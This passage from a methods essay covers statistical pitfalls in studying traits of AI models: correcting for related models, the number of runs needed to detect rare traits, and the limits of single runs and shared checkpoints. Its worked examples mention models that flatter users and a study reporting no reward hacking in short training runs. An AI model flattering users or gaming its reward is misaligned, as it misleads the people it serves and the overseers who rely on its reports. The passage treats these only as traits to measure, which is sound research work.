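A few closely related models can also create an apparent pattern. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After correcting for such guessing, Ali found only a borderline pattern and traced it to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

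Biologists call the mistake of counting relatives as independent "pseudoreplication". *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) gives an example in which one lineage has many similar members in the data and another has few. Counting every member makes one evolutionary pathway look about eight times as likely as the other, but the two look equally likely after correcting for shared descent. More often, the correction mainly increases an uncertainty estimate that was too small.

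Comparative methods correct for this by giving less weight to close relatives. Let $C$ be a table of the expected correlations between models, based on how much history each pair shares. If the models' trait levels are $y$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\mathbf 1^{T}C^{-1}y}{\mathbf 1^{T}C^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

If two fine-tuned copies of one model flatter users and an unrelated model doesn't, the simple average is 67 percent. If the copies have a correlation of 0.9, each gets a weight of 0.26 and the unrelated model gets 0.49, which lowers the average to 51 percent. Shared ancestry also matters when comparing objectives. If every model trained with one reward descends from one ancestor and every model trained with the other reward descends from another, there is only one independent comparison, however many models there are. Training some models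 from each family with each reward gives much better evidence.

Researchers who compare languages have the same problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that a common correction gives each language family its own average, but this ignores that some members of a family are more closely related than others. A full family tree accounts for those differences. For AI models, *LLM DNA* (2025) describes how to build one from differences in how models respond, and the result generally matches their known history. A developer could use such a tree when companies don't disclose which models they built on. But if the trait being tested helped determine the tree, the correction becomes circular, because models would count as relatives partly for sharing that trait.

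The usual biological corrections also assume that traits change at random along each branch. Laufer and colleagues found siblings that were more alike than parent and child, which doesn't fit that assumption. Merged models have several parents, so their history isn't a tree, and models trained separately can still share data. The table $C$ would need to include these connections, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company knows them.

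### How many runs are enough

If a trait doesn't appear in any of $n$ independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of runs that would have it is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 20 runs this gives 14 percent, which means that a trait that occurs in one run out of seven would still be absent from all 20 about 5 percent of the time. Detecting rarer traits reliably takes far more runs.

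| Share of runs with the trait | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Yang and Park found no successes in 25 runs of models that first learned about the two groups of cities separately and only later saw them combined. They give an upper bound of 11 percent on the success rate. But the 25 runs came from five pre-trained models with five fine-tuning seeds each, and they also found that the pre-training seed has a larger effect than the fine-tuning seed. If the pre-training seed determined the outcome, there would be only five independent runs and the bound would be 45 percent.

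A trait can also be absent because the agent never became capable enough to show it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no reward hacking in some short runs, but includes the caveat that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

For a difference between two averages, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5 percent significance level, when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

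$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. In their project, this came to about 11 runs per group for the largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. The estimates are themselves uncertain, because three runs had given them only a rough idea of $\sigma$. At the ends of their 95 percent interval for it, the requirement for the largest effect would be 3 runs or about 400. Applying the formula to Mendi and Bent's results gives about 30 runs per reward.

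### When there is only one large run

The largest models cost too much to train repeatedly, and one run is weak evidence of how often a trait occurs. Suppose one explanation gives the trait a 95 percent chance of appearing in any run, and another gives it a 50 percent chance. If the trait appears, the odds shift towards the first explanation by a factor of only 1.9. If it doesn't appear, they shift towards the second by a factor of 10. A single run is therefore more useful for ruling out an explanation that makes a trait nearly certain than for confirming such an explanation.

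Small replicas of the training process can show whether a trait varies between seeds, but the amount of variation may change with model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly grew more alike again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smallest. Small replicas could therefore exaggerate the role of chance in a large model's word predictions.

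The same may not hold for other traits. Yang and Park taught ten copies of the language model Pythia, which differed only in their pre-training seed, to combine facts about fictional people. When the copies had seen only the separate facts about a person, their accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 percent at 410 million. The spread was wider at the larger size, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting weights varied.

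A developer who can't afford replicas at every model size can repeat the configuration that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) relies mostly on single runs but uses three seeds for one three-billion-parameter model. In every category of practical tasks, the extra training stage had an effect in the same direction with all three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a developer with only one run could have concluded either that the stage helped or that it hurt.

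Checkpoints from the large run are useful too. If a trait appears suddenly after a change in the data, the change may have caused it, and a developer can test this by going back to the checkpoint before the change and continuing training without it. This takes much less compute than starting again. However, the checkpoints all share one history, so even a thousand of them are a sample of one pre-training run.

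The same limit applies to branched post-training, in which a developer fine-tunes one pre-trained model many times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three fine-tuning seeds to study human-like biases in language models, and checks whether the new versions show the same biases as the original released models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 67.2 to 69.2 percent across three seeds of its final training stage, but notes that this range doesn't measure variation in the full pipeline, because all three runs began from the same partly trained model.

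In Yang and Park's randomly chosen models, different fine-tuning seeds for the same pre-trained model gave a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Including the differences between pre-trained models raises it to about 4.2. A developer with one pre-trained model would therefore observe only about half of that spread, however many fine-tuned branches they had.
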